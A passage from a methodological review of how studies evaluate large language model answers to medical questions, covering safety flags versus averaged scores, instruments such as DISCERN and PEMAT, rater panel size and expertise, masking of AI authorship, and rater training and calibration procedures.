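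Raters can also agree closely on graded scales. *Evaluating a Guideline-Integrated Clinical Interaction Framework Vs a Standard Large Language Model*, a study of dietary advice for people with recurrent kidney stones, reports very high agreement on both three graded criteria and a yes/no safety item. These results support using narrow, well-defined questions more than they support any particular number of points. Liu and colleagues' checklists also show how to deal with omissions, because they name the required content in advance, but this approach requires a new checklist for each clinical situation.

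### Averages and safety flags

Many papers report an overall score averaged across criteria. If the warfarin reply gets 5 for accuracy, 5 for clarity, 5 for relevance, 3 for completeness and 1 for safety, its average is 3.8, the same as that of a safe reply with four 4s and a 3. Averaging lets clear writing offset a risk of serious bleeding, which few clinicians would accept.

In the study by Liu and colleagues, for example, reviewers recorded a yes/no "Harm Flag" in addition to the seven checklist items. They flagged any stated recommendation that could plausibly cause clinically relevant harm if a patient followed it without professional correction. Qwen averaged 6.44 out of 7 for guideline adherence, yet eight of its 36 answers were flagged. All eight were for patients recovering from hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disturbance caused by liver disease. Qwen averaged 5.36 in that group,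 but near-perfect scores for other patients raised the overall average.

A perfect checklist score did not rule out harm. According to a majority of reviewers, all 12 of DeepSeek's answers for patients with ascites, a build-up of fluid in the abdomen, met all seven items, but one of the 12 received a Harm Flag. A checklist measures whether an answer contains the right advice, and an answer that does can also contain something dangerous.

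Ruíz Núñez (2026), in *Evaluating large language model-generated oncology nutrition responses*, argues for treating such failures as vetoes. The proposed framework for evaluating advice on diet during cancer includes "critical safety flags" that researchers must not average with good scores elsewhere. The framework is conceptual and still needs testing, but the reasoning applies well beyond nutrition, because a good layout does not help a patient who follows a harmful instruction.

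Red flags do not always change which model looks worst. In *Nutrient Calculation Accuracy, Expert-Rated Clinical Appropriateness and Safety Indicators, and Reproducibility*, a study of diet plans for a hormonal disorder, Gemini 2.5 Flash had both the lowest scores for clinical appropriateness and the most red flags. But the higher-scoring models also had some risks, which a ranking by score would not have shown.

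Yes/no safety flags also lose information because they give equal weight to a delayed appointment and a fatal overdose unless researchers add levels of severity. Serious failures are rare, so estimates of their rate are imprecise. In the cirrhosis study, Claude had one flagged answer out of 36, and the confidence interval for the true rate of flagged answers runs from 0.5% to 14.2%.

Researchers also need a rule for combining flags from several raters. Liu and colleagues counted an answer as harmful if at least two of the three reviewers flagged it, and as safe otherwise. The reviewers disagreed on about nine of the 144 answers. A more cautious team might count an answer as harmful if even one reviewer flagged it. Because Liu and colleagues published each reviewer's scores, readers can apply this stricter rule themselves.

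Listing criteria separately doesn't guarantee that raters judged them separately. A rater who likes an answer may score it highly on every criterion. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* describes evidence that scores on different criteria become less correlated when raters judge them in separate tasks, although this costs more. A report should therefore state whether raters scored all the criteria together.

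### Instruments made for leaflets

Even a validated instrument measures only what its developers built it to measure. For example, the University of Oxford explains that people can use DISCERN without specialist knowledge. It therefore can't assess whether the evidence behind a publication is accurate, since that would require checking other sources.

PEMAT has a similar limit. It measures how easily people can understand materials and act on them, but not accuracy or comprehensiveness, so material with a high score can still contain false information. The invented warfarin reply might score well because its instructions are clear and easy to follow. The version for printed materials has 17 items on understandability and seven on actionability. According to *What Is the PEMAT?*, a guide from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, PEMAT's developers tested the tool over four rounds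 with raters who had no training in it. They also used consumer testing and comparisons with readability measures to check that it captured understandability and actionability.

Researchers disagree about whether DISCERN suits chatbot answers, which often lack the sources and dates that count toward a DISCERN score. *Assessing the Quality, Readability, and Acceptability of AI-Generated Information*, a study of ChatGPT's information on plastic surgery, raises the argument that DISCERN is unsuitable for such text because it was made for leaflets and websites.

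*Assessing Readability and DISCERN Quality of Osteoporosis Education Materials* defends DISCERN, arguing that low scores for missing sources and dates are a real finding about chatbots and don't bias comparisons between models that received identical prompts. This is reasonable for ranking chatbots but works less well for comparing a chatbot with a leaflet, because missing sources and dates can lower a chatbot's total score by up to eight points out of 80, whatever the quality of its medical advice.

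Other researchers alter the instrument. *Assessing the quality and readability of patient education materials on chemotherapy cardiotoxicity* omits DISCERN's three questions about sources. An answer that scores 1 on those questions and 4 on the other 12 averages 3.4 with them and 4.0 without them. The study also replaces the overall rating with the average of the remaining items, so raters can no longer give a low overall rating because of one serious shortcoming, as the original form allows.

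Under the University of Oxford's instructions, users should apply DISCERN as a whole rather than pick out individual questions, though they may omit one that is irrelevant to a publication. These two studies differ on whether a question about sources is irrelevant to a chatbot or is one that chatbots fail. Omitting the question and scoring it are both workable if the paper reports which was done.

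*Evaluation of ChatGPT as a Source of Patient-Oriented Information on Gingival Recession* explains clearly how and why it changed a validated scale. It dropped the quality-of-life item from the six-item Brief DISCERN because short chatbot answers addressed the topic rarely and inconsistently. It also cautions readers to interpret the five-item form as specific to the study.

Studies that use every item of an instrument still need to explain how they applied it. In *Evaluation and Comparison of Large Language Model Responses to Frequently Asked Questions*, about pain around the kneecap, raters applied the full DISCERN to each answer. The paper acknowledges that this is not how the instrument is usually used, and states that nobody separately checked the answers for factual errors, important omissions or harmful recommendations. Without that statement, readers could easily take "validated"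 and "quality" to mean that someone had.

Some newer instruments are designed for AI. *Cross-linguistic differences in responses to patient queries on osteonecrosis* describes one called QAMAI, which scores medical answers from language models for accuracy, clarity, relevance, completeness, source quality and usefulness. It suits these answers better than a questionnaire designed for leaflets, but its total runs from 6 to 30, so high scores on the other criteria can still mask a low score for accuracy.

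### One set of criteria or many

Yang and colleagues argue that no single standard would be adequate, because a good answer for a surgeon differs from a good answer for a patient. Shared criteria would, however, make results far easier to compare across studies. In their review, 27% of the 26 clinical studies and 11% of the 45 public health studies assessed agreement with guidelines, while 27% of clinical studies and 44% of public health studies assessed understandability. With so few studies, chance may explain part of these differences. The percentages also reflect what researchers chose to measure, which isn't always what they should have measured.

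The cirrhosis study offers a stronger argument for tailoring checklists to patient groups. Salt restriction is central to advice for a patient with ascites, and avoiding needless protein restriction is central for one recovering from hepatic encephalopathy. A single checklist for both patients would have to be vague about each. Liu and colleagues therefore used a different checklist for each group and did not pool individual items across groups. Medical specialties are also writing their own frameworks, such as *The IMPACT framework for evaluating generative AI in critical care* (IMPACT Group, 2026).

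Teams that need specialised criteria could still share definitions of a few core qualities, such as usefulness, and then add the reference standard and checklist items that suit their patients. Yang and colleagues themselves call for a standardised framework that reflects differences between settings. "Agreement with the current guideline" can mean the same thing in liver disease and in surgery even though the guidelines differ. Scores from the two fields would not be interchangeable, since one guideline may be harder to follow than another, but a reader would know that both measured the same kind of quality.

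Full reporting is useful even when studies define their criteria differently. If readers can see that one study counted omissions under accuracy and another under completeness, they can avoid comparing the scores as if they measured the same thing, and may be able to rescore published answers under a single definition.

### What a paper should disclose

Most of these details fit in a scoring manual attached as an appendix, which is where Liu and colleagues put theirs. For criteria and scales, a paper should state:

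- the full definition of each criterion, in the words the raters saw, including what it excludes;
- which criterion, if any, covers omissions, outdated advice and potential harm;
- the reference standard for each criterion, with its date or version, and what raters did when it gave no answer;
- the rule for mixed cases, such as correct advice alongside a contradiction or a dangerous omission;
- the number of scale points and the anchor for each one, or a statement that some points had none;
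- whether raters judged whole answers, sentences or single facts, how many of these they scored per answer, and whether they scored all criteria together;
- when the researchers settled the definitions, relative to collecting and scoring the answers;
- for an existing instrument, the version, every item added, dropped or reworded, and whether anyone has tested that version on chatbot answers;
- how the researchers combined scores across raters, criteria and answers, including any scale points they merged afterwards;
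- the number of ratings at each scale point, for each criterion and each model;
- what counted as a safety failure, how many raters had to flag it, and how many answers from each model failed, separately from any average.

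## Who the raters are and whether they know the source

Raters who answer the same question about the same text can reach very different results. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025) put 70 drug queries, nearly all from physicians, to ChatGPT 3.5, and three physicians checked the answers for factual errors. A resident with one year of experience found errors in 32 answers (46%), a resident with four years in 23 (33%), and a clinical pharmacologist with 23 years in 39 (56%).

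Krichevsky and colleagues attribute the difference to expertise, which is plausible for the pharmacologist. But the newer resident found more errors than the more experienced one, and with only one rater at each level, nobody can separate the effect of experience from that of personal strictness. The raters' comments also show that they sometimes counted omissions as errors.

### Profession, experience and recruitment

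A study can describe its panel well in a few lines. In *ChatGPT for diabetes education*, the raters were five endocrinologists with at least ten years of experience in managing diabetes. All worked in specialist care in Navi Mumbai, India, none was an author, and all knew that a chatbot had written the answers.

Readers can use the specialty to judge which errors the raters were likely to notice. An endocrinologist should spot a wrong insulin dose, but a rater described only as a "clinician" could be a surgeon who has not adjusted insulin for years. The workplace matters because colleagues share protocols and habits, so five specialists from one hospital might all mark an answer down for departing from local practice. Tam and colleagues found that studies of tools for clinicians mostly recruited their raters within a single institution.

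Recruitment figures show how selective the panel was. Reis, Albergaria and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Generated Patient Instructions for Prescriptions in Primary Health Care*, sent 1,111 email invitations to health professionals in Brazil. 134 people agreed to take part, and 62 scored at least one item. None were paid. Volunteers may be unusually interested in AI, and a reader who saw only "62 health professionals" would have no reason to consider this.

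Studies should also disclose how many raters they excluded and why. *Large Language Models as a New Tool for Therapists* reports that 71 people opened the survey and 54 remained in the analysis. It excluded ten for incomplete responses, five for failing attention checks, one for giving every item the same rating and one for lacking relevant experience. It also discloses that five raters were not currently seeing patients, although the entry criteria required it.

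Payment can attract specialists who are too busy to volunteer. But a fee per answer rewards speed, and a fee from the model's developer gives raters a reason to please the developer. A paper should state who paid the raters and what they were paid for.

### How many raters

Tam and colleagues broke down the panels in their 142 studies by the model's intended use. The table shows the four main uses.

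| Use | Median raters | Mean raters | Median outputs scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical decision support | 2 | 4 | 22 |
| Medical exams and education | 3 | 7 | 50 |
| Answering patients' questions | 3 | 12 | 50 |
| Patient education | 4 | 8 | 48 |

The means exceed the medians because a few studies had very large panels; only three of the 142 had more than 50 raters. Studies of decision support, where a bad answer can directly affect treatment, had the smallest typical panel. Tam and colleagues suggest that suitable raters for these studies are harder to find and more expensive.

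Yang and colleagues found similarly small panels in the 71 studies they reviewed. Of the 68 that described their raters clearly, 47 had five or fewer, including 22 with one or two. In 51 of the 71 studies, all the raters were clinicians from a single specialty. Only nine studies combined clinicians with other people, such as patients or students, and all nine concerned public health.

A paper needs to give both the size of its panel and the number of people who scored each answer, because the two can differ greatly. The Brazilian study had 62 raters, but they produced 198 evaluations of 48 texts, or about four per text. Random assignment spread these unevenly, leaving eight texts with one rater and two with none. *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2024) had six clinicians, with three scoring each answer.

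### Why more answers cannot make up for few raters

Suppose that in the invented study with a mean accuracy of 4.2, all three physicians scored all 100 answers. Statisticians call this a crossed design. The mean could have come out differently for three reasons. Other physicians might have been stricter or more lenient, other questions might have produced better or worse answers, and individual ratings also vary in ways that neither explains, as when one physician happens to dislike one particular answer. This last part is the residual. The variance of the mean, a measure of its uncertainty, is the sum of three terms:

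> (rater variance ÷ raters) + (answer variance ÷ answers) + (residual variance ÷ (raters × answers))

Suppose the standard deviations are 0.4 points between raters, 0.8 between answers and 0.6 for the residual. The variances are then 0.16, 0.64 and 0.36. With three raters and 100 answers, the squared standard error is 0.16/3 + 0.64/100 + 0.36/300, or about 0.061, so the standard error is about 0.25 points.

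Raters account for 0.053 of the 0.061 variance, and adding answers does not reduce that part. With three raters, the standard error would be 0.23 even with an unlimited number of answers.

| Raters | Answers | Total ratings | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 300 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 0.23 |
| 6 | 50 | 300 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 100 | 600 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 22 | 44 | 0.34 |

Doubling the raters and halving the answers improves the result more than collecting ten times as many answers, and it requires no extra ratings. The last row uses the two medians for decision support from Tam and colleagues' review.

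Treating the 300 ratings as independent would give a standard error of about 0.06 and a range of roughly 4.1 to 4.3 for the true mean. The correct range is at least as wide as 3.7 to 4.7. Readers can notice the mistake only if the paper states how many people produced the ratings.

If the three physicians had divided the answers among themselves, the standard error would still be about 0.25, with a third as many ratings. But nobody could then tell a lenient rater from one who happened to receive better answers.

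Comparisons between models are less vulnerable. If the same three physicians score two models, a lenient physician raises both means and the effect cancels out in the difference, although a physician's preference for one model's style still affects the result. A small panel can therefore be better at ranking two models than at establishing that either deserves a 4.2. The formula also requires the raters to be a random sample of the physicians whose opinion matters. Three colleagues from one department are not a random sample, so the real uncertainty is probably larger than the formula gives.

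### When raters cannot judge the criterion

Adding raters does not help if they are the wrong people to ask. Yang and colleagues found studies in which clinicians scored how understandable or empathetic patients would find an answer. Clinicians know the vocabulary, so they have to guess what patients would find hard to understand.

In *Large language model answers medical questions about standard pathology reports* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), six gastroenterologists and seven outpatients rated the same answers to six questions about colorectal cancer reports, some by ChatGPT and some by physicians. On the item "The answers are easy to understand", rated on a seven-point scale, the gastroenterologists' mean was higher than the outpatients' in all 12 comparisons, by 0.4 to 1.9 points. The largest gap was for the physicians' explanation of immunohistochemistry (a method of staining tissue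 to identify proteins), which gastroenterologists rated 5.6 and outpatients 3.7.

The two groups also sometimes ranked the sources differently. For advice on follow-up, gastroenterologists rated the physicians' answers easier to understand (6.3 versus 5.7), while patients gave both sources 5.1. Seven patients are too few to estimate the gap precisely, but its direction was consistent.

Kim and colleagues found a similar mismatch between lay participants' satisfaction and clinicians' ratings. The 30 lay participants were most satisfied with the AI's answers to cardiology questions, whereas clinicians had rated answers about endocrinology highest for information quality and empathy. The lay participants had not written the messages, so they too were proxies for the patients.

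Research on empathy relies heavily on such stand-ins. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 studies, 13 of which found chatbots significantly more empathetic. In five of the 15, health professionals were the only raters. When patients or other lay people also rated the answers, they often agreed with the professionals about which source was better, but the size of the gap could differ greatly between the groups. In one study of questions about lupus, rheumatologists reading in Chinese scored ChatGPT 0.48 points above the human answers on a 0-to-10 scale, while patients scored it 0.18 above. In English, the gap was 0.13 for rheumatologists and 1.32 for patients.

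Clinicians may not agree with one another about such qualities. *The Potential Role of Large Language Models in Assisting Patients*, a study of emergency care questions, found an intraclass correlation between clinicians of −0.18 for both clarity and empathy, so their scores were not consistent. The correlation was also close to zero for completeness, which clinicians should be able to judge, so a mismatch between the raters and the qualities they rated cannot fully explain the disagreement.

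Studies can also ask patients to rate answers on criteria that patients are poorly placed to judge. In *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Model and Physician-Generated Responses*, patients rated the completeness of answers about weight-loss surgery at 4.5 when a model had written them and 3.4 when a physician had. Patients know whether an answer covers what they wanted to ask, but they usually cannot tell whether it omits a complication they have never heard of.

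Studies can assign different criteria to different groups of raters. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, a study of end-of-life care, health professionals scored two criteria and everyone else scored only empathy. If a paper lists its raters and criteria separately, readers can't tell which group scored which criteria.

### Authors as raters

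The three raters in Krichevsky and colleagues' study were also authors of the paper. Krichevsky and colleagues acknowledge that this may have biased the scores, but argue that the work needed the raters' particular levels of expertise and that leaving them off the author list would have been misleading. This is a fair reason to list them as authors, but someone who helped to plan a comparison may still expect a certain result, and independent physicians with one, four and 23 years of experience are not rare.

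Commercial ties and authorship are separate issues, and a study can address only one of them. *Iterative Multidisciplinary Development and Evaluation of a Patient-Facing Social Determinants of Health Chatbot* describes a tool that helps patients with needs such as housing. A co-founder of the organisation that plans to deploy it wrote the chatbot's instructions but did no rating. The three raters had no commercial interest, but all belonged to the research team and had joined discussions about the tool's development. The paper discloses both the co-founder's role and the raters' involvement. Calling them "independent raters" would have been accurate in that they scored separately, but it would have misled readers about their ties to the project.

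*Evaluation of large language model responses to patient questions* describes a stricter arrangement in which each expert had only one role. The two clinical pharmacists who scored answers about blood thinners did not help choose the questions or write the human answers. Small teams may not have enough people for this, but they can still list who did what.

### What a known source does to the scores

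Experiments that change only the label provide the clearest evidence that knowing the source affects ratings. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) showed identical medical advice to 2,280 people across two experiments. They told participants that the advice came from a physician, an AI, or a physician working with an AI. Participants rated advice with either AI label as slightly less reliable and less empathetic than advice labelled as a physician's, by roughly 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations. The label had no detectable effect on how easy they found the advice to understand.

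Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, varied both the labeled author and the real author of answers to a patient's question. Each participant read one answer and rated its empathy from 1 to 5.

| Real author | Participants told "chatbot" | Participants told "physician" |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 3.30 | 3.65 |
| Physician | 2.33 | 2.58 |

Labeling a response as a physician's rather than a chatbot's added 0.25 to 0.35 points, while responses actually written by the chatbot scored about a full point higher than those written by physicians. The label's effect was too small to reverse the ranking here, but it could easily reverse the ranking of two sources closer in quality.

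Ruben and colleagues kept 1,454 of this experiment's 2,484 recruits after several checks, including whether participants remembered the stated author. Of those kept, 978 had seen the physician label and 476 the chatbot label, so the groups may no longer have been fully comparable. The result still fits Reis, Reis and Kunde's findings. *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* also cites nine studies by Rubin and colleagues, with 6,282 participants, in which identical AI-written messages of emotional support seemed more empathetic when attributed to people.

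Most raters of medical answers are clinicians, and the evidence about them is less direct. In *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, 276 clinicians read about a physician and rated the physician's clinical skill out of 7. They gave 5.93 when the physician used no AI, 3.79 when the physician relied mainly on it, and 4.99 when the physician used it to verify a decision. This experiment shows that clinicians rate a colleague lower for using AI, but it does not measure how they would score an answer labelled with its source.

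Raters' expectations can also bias scores in a model's favour. In *An Assessment of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.0 Responses to Scoliosis FAQs*, six spine surgeons knew which version had produced each answer. The paper rightly notes that this could have biased their ratings in either direction, since they might have favoured the newer version or demanded more of it.

### Hiding the source

Researchers usually mask answers much as Kara and Işık did, by shuffling them and removing anything that identifies the source. But "masked" can mean several things. Raters may know that all the answers come from chatbots but not which chatbot wrote each one. They may know that some answers come from people but not which ones, or they may not know that AI is involved. In the social-needs study, "masked" means that raters could not see one another's scores. Many papers don't mention masking, and those that do should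 state what the raters knew.

Removing names often does not hide the source. Krichevsky and colleagues deleted phrases such as "I am an artificial intelligence" and randomly ordered each pair of answers, but their raters still identified the chatbot's answer in 69, 70 and 70 of the 70 pairs. Length was one possible clue, since the chatbot's answers had a median of 186 words and the physicians' had 77. In *User evaluation of AI- and human-generated responses in digital health communication*, the AI responses were about 290 words long and the human responses about 55. In *Doctor AI?*, the single rater who guessed the source correctly for four of five questions cited superfluous information and wording that clinicians would not typically use.

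Researchers can edit out such clues, but raters would then be scoring a text that no patient would receive. Cutting a chatbot's answer to 77 words, for example, may remove a mistake or a useful warning. Papers should therefore report any editing, ideally with both versions in an appendix.

Raters can sometimes identify the source of an answer from its content. *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues, 2026) compared models with and without access to a German guideline on mouth cancer. The original guideline-based system cited sources in 89% of its answers, far more than the others, so the researchers deleted citations from every answer and had three experts score them again. The experts still guessed correctly 98.5% of the time whether a model had used the guideline. Vollmer and colleagues suspect that the guideline-based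 answers were recognisably more complete and better grounded. If so, the researchers could not have masked the answers better without removing the quality that the experts were there to judge.

Because the masking failed, they based their causal claims on measures that did not depend on the experts. They also warn that the experts' very high agreement does not make up for this failure. Krichevsky and colleagues' results need similar caution, although some of the chatbot's errors are serious no matter who notices them. For example, it described Actrapid, a brand of insulin, as a painkiller.

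### Checking whether masking worked

Studies usually check masking by asking raters to guess the source and comparing their accuracy with chance. In *Response Quality of AI-Generated Answers to Orthodontic Patient Concerns*, three raters each tried to identify the model behind 30 answers. They were right 42%, 38% and 47% of the time, where chance was 33%, and the paper concludes that the masking worked. But with so few guesses, a rater who scored 47% could plausibly have a true accuracy above 60%. The percentages are also unclear, because 42% and 38% of 30 are not whole numbers. The researchers may have left out guesses of "unsure", but readers would need the counts to know.

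Identifying the source far less often than chance can also be a sign that blinding failed. In *AI-Generated Exposure Hierarchies for Body Dysmorphic Disorder*, raters saw 18 pairs of treatment plans, each with one plan by an expert and one by ChatGPT. One rater identified ChatGPT's plan correctly only once. Guessing would have given about nine correct answers, so this rater could evidently tell the two sources apart but had the labels backwards. If the rater also preferred plans that seemed human, ChatGPT would have benefited.

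Accuracy near chance is more reassuring, because raters then mistake the source of human and AI answers about equally often. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues (2025) achieved this with newspaper advice on mental health. They instructed GPT-4 to imitate the column's style and removed signs of AI writing such as bullet points. The 43 clinicians guessed the source correctly 45% of the time. However, they rated answers they attributed to an expert 4.12 out of 5 for emotional empathy, compared with 2.42 for answers they attributed to an AI.

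Franke Föyen and colleagues interpret this gap as bias in favour of experts. It could also arise if clinicians who found an answer cold concluded that an AI had written it. The researchers did not randomly assign beliefs about who wrote each answer, so their data cannot separate the two explanations. The gap of 1.7 points is much larger than the label effects in the randomised experiments.

The timing of the guess also matters, because raters who have to name the source before they score may start looking for clues. *Can AI Write MCQs?*, a study of nursing exam questions, collected the guesses only after the quality ratings. Guessing therefore could not affect the scores, though raters could still have based their guesses on the scores they had given.

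Some studies cannot guarantee masking and can only describe its limits. *Evaluating search-enabled large language model interfaces for mpox public health consultation* reports that the researchers coded the chatbots' names and removed identifiable cues where possible, but did not randomise the order of the six answers to each question. It adds that raters might have recognised a chatbot from its style, structure or way of presenting sources. Readers can judge the scores far more easily with that description than with the word "blinded" alone.

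## Instructions, training and worked examples given to raters

Even experienced specialists need some preparation to use a new rating form in the same way, and papers often cover that preparation in a sentence or two. In *Assessing the reliability of AI-generated responses to patient-oriented lung cancer questions*, two thoracic surgeons first scored pilot responses independently "to calibrate scoring criteria". That sentence omits how many responses they practised on, which chatbots wrote them, how far the surgeons disagreed and whether anything changed as a result. The surgeons were also told to focus exclusively on factual content and clinical applicability, so that recognisable formatting would not sway them. But they also scored readability, and readers would need the full instructions to see how the surgeons were supposed to do both.

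### Four kinds of preparation

"Raters were trained" can mean that they received written instructions, heard an explanation of the task, studied scored examples, or took part in calibration (practice scoring followed by discussion). A study may combine these, and each calls for different disclosures.

| Preparation | What raters get | What a paper should disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | Definitions, anchors and rules | The full text, who wrote it, and the version used for the final scores |
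| Explanation of the task | A meeting or recording that goes through the instructions | Its length, who led it, who attended, and any advice that is not in the written text |
| Scored examples | Answers shown with the score the researchers consider right | The examples, their scores and the reasons, which models wrote them, and whether raters scored them before seeing the expected score |
| Calibration rounds | Practice answers to score alone and then discuss | The number of rounds, the number and source of answers in each, the pass mark, what happened to raters who missed it, and every later change to the instructions |

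Some recent studies report some of this information. In *Safety, accuracy, empathy, information quality, and readability of publicly accessible LLM-based chatbots*, a study of questions about brain injury, five raters received a scoring manual with definitions and anchors. The paper gives the initials of the people who wrote and reviewed the manual. The raters then practised on a "small sample" of answers, but the paper does not give its size. In *The use of different artificial intelligence-powered chatbots to answer questions*, a study about dental implants, two specialists practised on 40 question-and-answer pairs, and a third settled the disagreements they could not resolve.

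Both studies left the practice answers out of the final analysis. Raters who have discussed an answer no longer score it independently, so including those answers would have made agreement look better than it was.

Mei and colleagues describe their own training in more detail than most of the papers they reviewed do. Their three contributors attended a meeting about the coding scheme and coded ten papers independently. The lead authors compared the results with their own, discussed disagreements with each contributor separately, and clarified ambiguous definitions. The contributors coded five more papers as a second test. The process took three weeks, and all three contributors reached 73% agreement before starting on their own batches.

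Mei and colleagues report two different sets of agreement figures for yes-or-no questions. Their methods section gives 81% agreement and a kappa of 0.51, but the short model passage they include to show other authors how to report such details gives 73% and 0.54. The figures may come from different rounds or different sets of questions, but readers have to guess. Researchers should state which round, raters and answers each figure covers.

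### The QUEST procedure

Tam and colleagues set out a fuller procedure in their QUEST framework. Put in order, it has seven steps:

1. The team drafts a guideline that lists the possible scores for each criterion and defines each one.
2. All raters receive training on the questionnaire and the guideline.
3. The raters score a first set of outputs.
4. The team measures agreement, and the raters discuss their disagreements with the help of an expert panel.
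5. The team revises the guideline in light of the discussion.
6. The raters retrain on the revised version.
7. They score again, and the cycle repeats until they reach a set level of agreement, such as a Cohen's kappa of 0.7 or above.

The team then takes the mean or median of the raters' scores on each criterion.

Tam and colleagues imagine a hospital that wants a model to summarise emergency-department notes. A committee drafts a guideline and recruits four physicians, two nurses and a pharmacist as raters. They get two hours of training and then score ten practice outputs alongside the original medical records. After discussion of how closely the raters agreed, the committee updates the guideline, and the raters complete the final evaluation over two weeks. The planned sample is at least 130 notes.

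QUEST recommends six raters for clinical applications, but the imagined case gives the framework's required minimum as seven. A second imagined case, on sorting emergency patients by urgency, uses six. The seven may be a slip, but because of it, readers cannot tell from "we followed QUEST" how many raters a study had.

The order of events also differs. In the imagined case, the raters practise on ten outputs before the main scoring, and they do not retrain or repeat the practice after the guideline changes. In the general description, the team measures agreement after the raters have completed the evaluation, and the raters repeat the evaluation until they agree. If they score the same outputs again, the final scores come from people who have already discussed those outputs. A paper that cites QUEST should therefore state whether its raters repeated the practice or the main scoring, and whether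 each round used new outputs.

Cohen's kappa compares two raters at a time, and seven raters form 21 pairs. A team also has to specify whether every pair must reach the pass mark of 0.7 or only the average, and whether the pass mark applies to each criterion separately.

Ten outputs are also too few to reliably show how raters handle rare, serious errors. If 5% of a model's summaries contain a dangerous mistake, a random sample of ten has a 60% chance of containing none. The raters could then agree on all ten without discussing what counts as dangerous. Deliberately including some difficult outputs avoids this problem, provided the paper explains how the team chose them.

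### The trouble with repeating until raters agree

Raters can come to agree on a mistaken reading of a criterion. The invented reply about ibuprofen and warfarin omits the risk of bleeding. Suppose one physician gives it a 2 for accuracy, and two give it a 5 because each statement in it is true. After discussion, the team sides with the majority and adds a rule that omissions do not affect accuracy. In the next round, all three give similar replies a 5. Agreement is now perfect, but unless another criterion covers omissions, the scores no longer reflect the danger that one physician had noticed.

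Seniority can have the same effect as a majority. The physicians in Tam and colleagues' imagined panel are one attending (a fully qualified senior doctor), one fellow and two residents (doctors still in training). A resident may find it easier to agree with the attending than to argue, particularly if the attending speaks first.

Raters who repeat an agreement test are also more likely to pass it by luck. Suppose two raters mark answers as acceptable or unacceptable, each accepts about half, and they have a 75% chance of agreeing on any one answer. Their true kappa is 0.5. To reach a kappa of 0.7 on a test of ten answers, they would usually need to agree on nine, and they have a 24% chance of doing so by luck. If they never improve but take the test three times with new answers each time, they have a 57% chance of passing at least once. A paper that reports only the successful round would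 make a lucky result look like an effect of training.

A fixed kappa threshold can also lead to unnecessary retraining. In *Quality, readability, and clinical-risk signals of default public-interface LLM responses*, a study of questions about surgery and blood vessels, raters gave the same score to 98.2% of 110 answers on each of two clinical scales. Weighted kappa was only 0.49, with a confidence interval from about 0 to 1, because almost all answers received the same score. A team that applied the 0.7 rule literally would have to keep retraining these raters, even though they disagreed on only two answers per scale.

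The argument for practice is that raters can interpret the same written definitions differently. *Guidelines*, a 2017 set of recommendations on observing medical trainees, explains that supervisors who watch the same consultation rate it differently whatever form they use, because they notice different things and apply criteria shaped by their own training and experience. It recommends training observers towards common standards, but adds that training cannot remove the problem completely. On this view, low agreement in the first round often means that raters are still applying slightly different criteria, and a paper would mislead readers if it presented that figure as a measure of the quality of the final scores.

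In *Effects of online frame-of-reference training on assessment accuracy*, an experiment with student examinations, Watari, Ohtsuka and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 36 physical therapists, none of whom had examined students in this format before, to two groups. One group studied only the written rubric. The other had two 90-minute online sessions of frame-of-reference training, in which raters score examples and discuss how their scores compare with an agreed standard. The trained group's scores were closer to the correct ones, both immediately after training and a month later. Both groups had the rubric, so the rubric alone does not explain the difference.

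Raters can also disagree without either being wrong. Edwards, Yeates and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding contexts and mechanisms through which video based benchmarking promotes alignment*, contrast the view that differences between assessors are errors with the view that they can be legitimate differences between experts. The first view prevails in clinical examinations, where students need to face the same standard. Evaluations of chatbots involve both kinds of disagreement. Physicians who disagree about the maximum dose of ibuprofen can look it up, but they may have good reasons to disagree about whether a mild symptom needs an appointment today or next week. Training can fairly teach raters the correct dose, but if it also teaches them a single answer about the appointment, the mean score will hide the fact that competent physicians disagree.

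Four figures or records would let people on both sides judge the result:

- agreement in the first round, before any discussion, and the number of answers it covers;
- the number of rounds, with the wording that changed after each;
- agreement on new answers that the raters scored independently after the last change;
- how closely the panel's final scores match those of a qualified person who took no part in the training.

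First-round agreement shows roughly what another team could expect if it used the same instructions without the discussion. Agreement on new answers shows whether the training worked beyond the examples. The outside rater can catch a mistake that the whole panel shares, but may repeat it if they follow the same instructions. It would help if this rater also marked any answer they would not want a patient to follow, regardless of what the instructions say.

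Studies can produce these figures without much extra work. The surgical study reports agreement before adjudication. An anesthesiologist also scored 25 of its answers separately, without knowing which chatbot had written them, and matched the final scores on 24.

*ChatGPT-Generated Advice on Sun Protection and Skin Cancer Prevention* includes every rating the two raters gave before reaching consensus. They agreed on 33 of 36 ratings, and all three disagreements were about completeness. They resolved two by averaging their scores and one when the second rater deferred to the first. A reader who saw only the consensus scores would not know that completeness was the one criterion the raters had interpreted differently.

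*Thomson* (2026) describes a workflow for collecting expert judgements in any field, in which raters score independently first and then discuss only selected disagreements. Teams that follow this order can report a figure based on the scores given before discussion.

### What training does to scores

Controlled tests of rater training are hard to find in medical model evaluation. The closest evidence is a before-and-after comparison in *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (Badawi, Olatosi and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether chatbots' answers about mental health encourage people to rely on the chatbot instead of their own judgement. Seven graduate students in clinical psychology scored a set of answers on 20 items, attended a workshop about their disagreements, and then scored a second set. Badawi and colleagues compared each student's scores with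 the consensus of the three experts who had written the scoring scheme.

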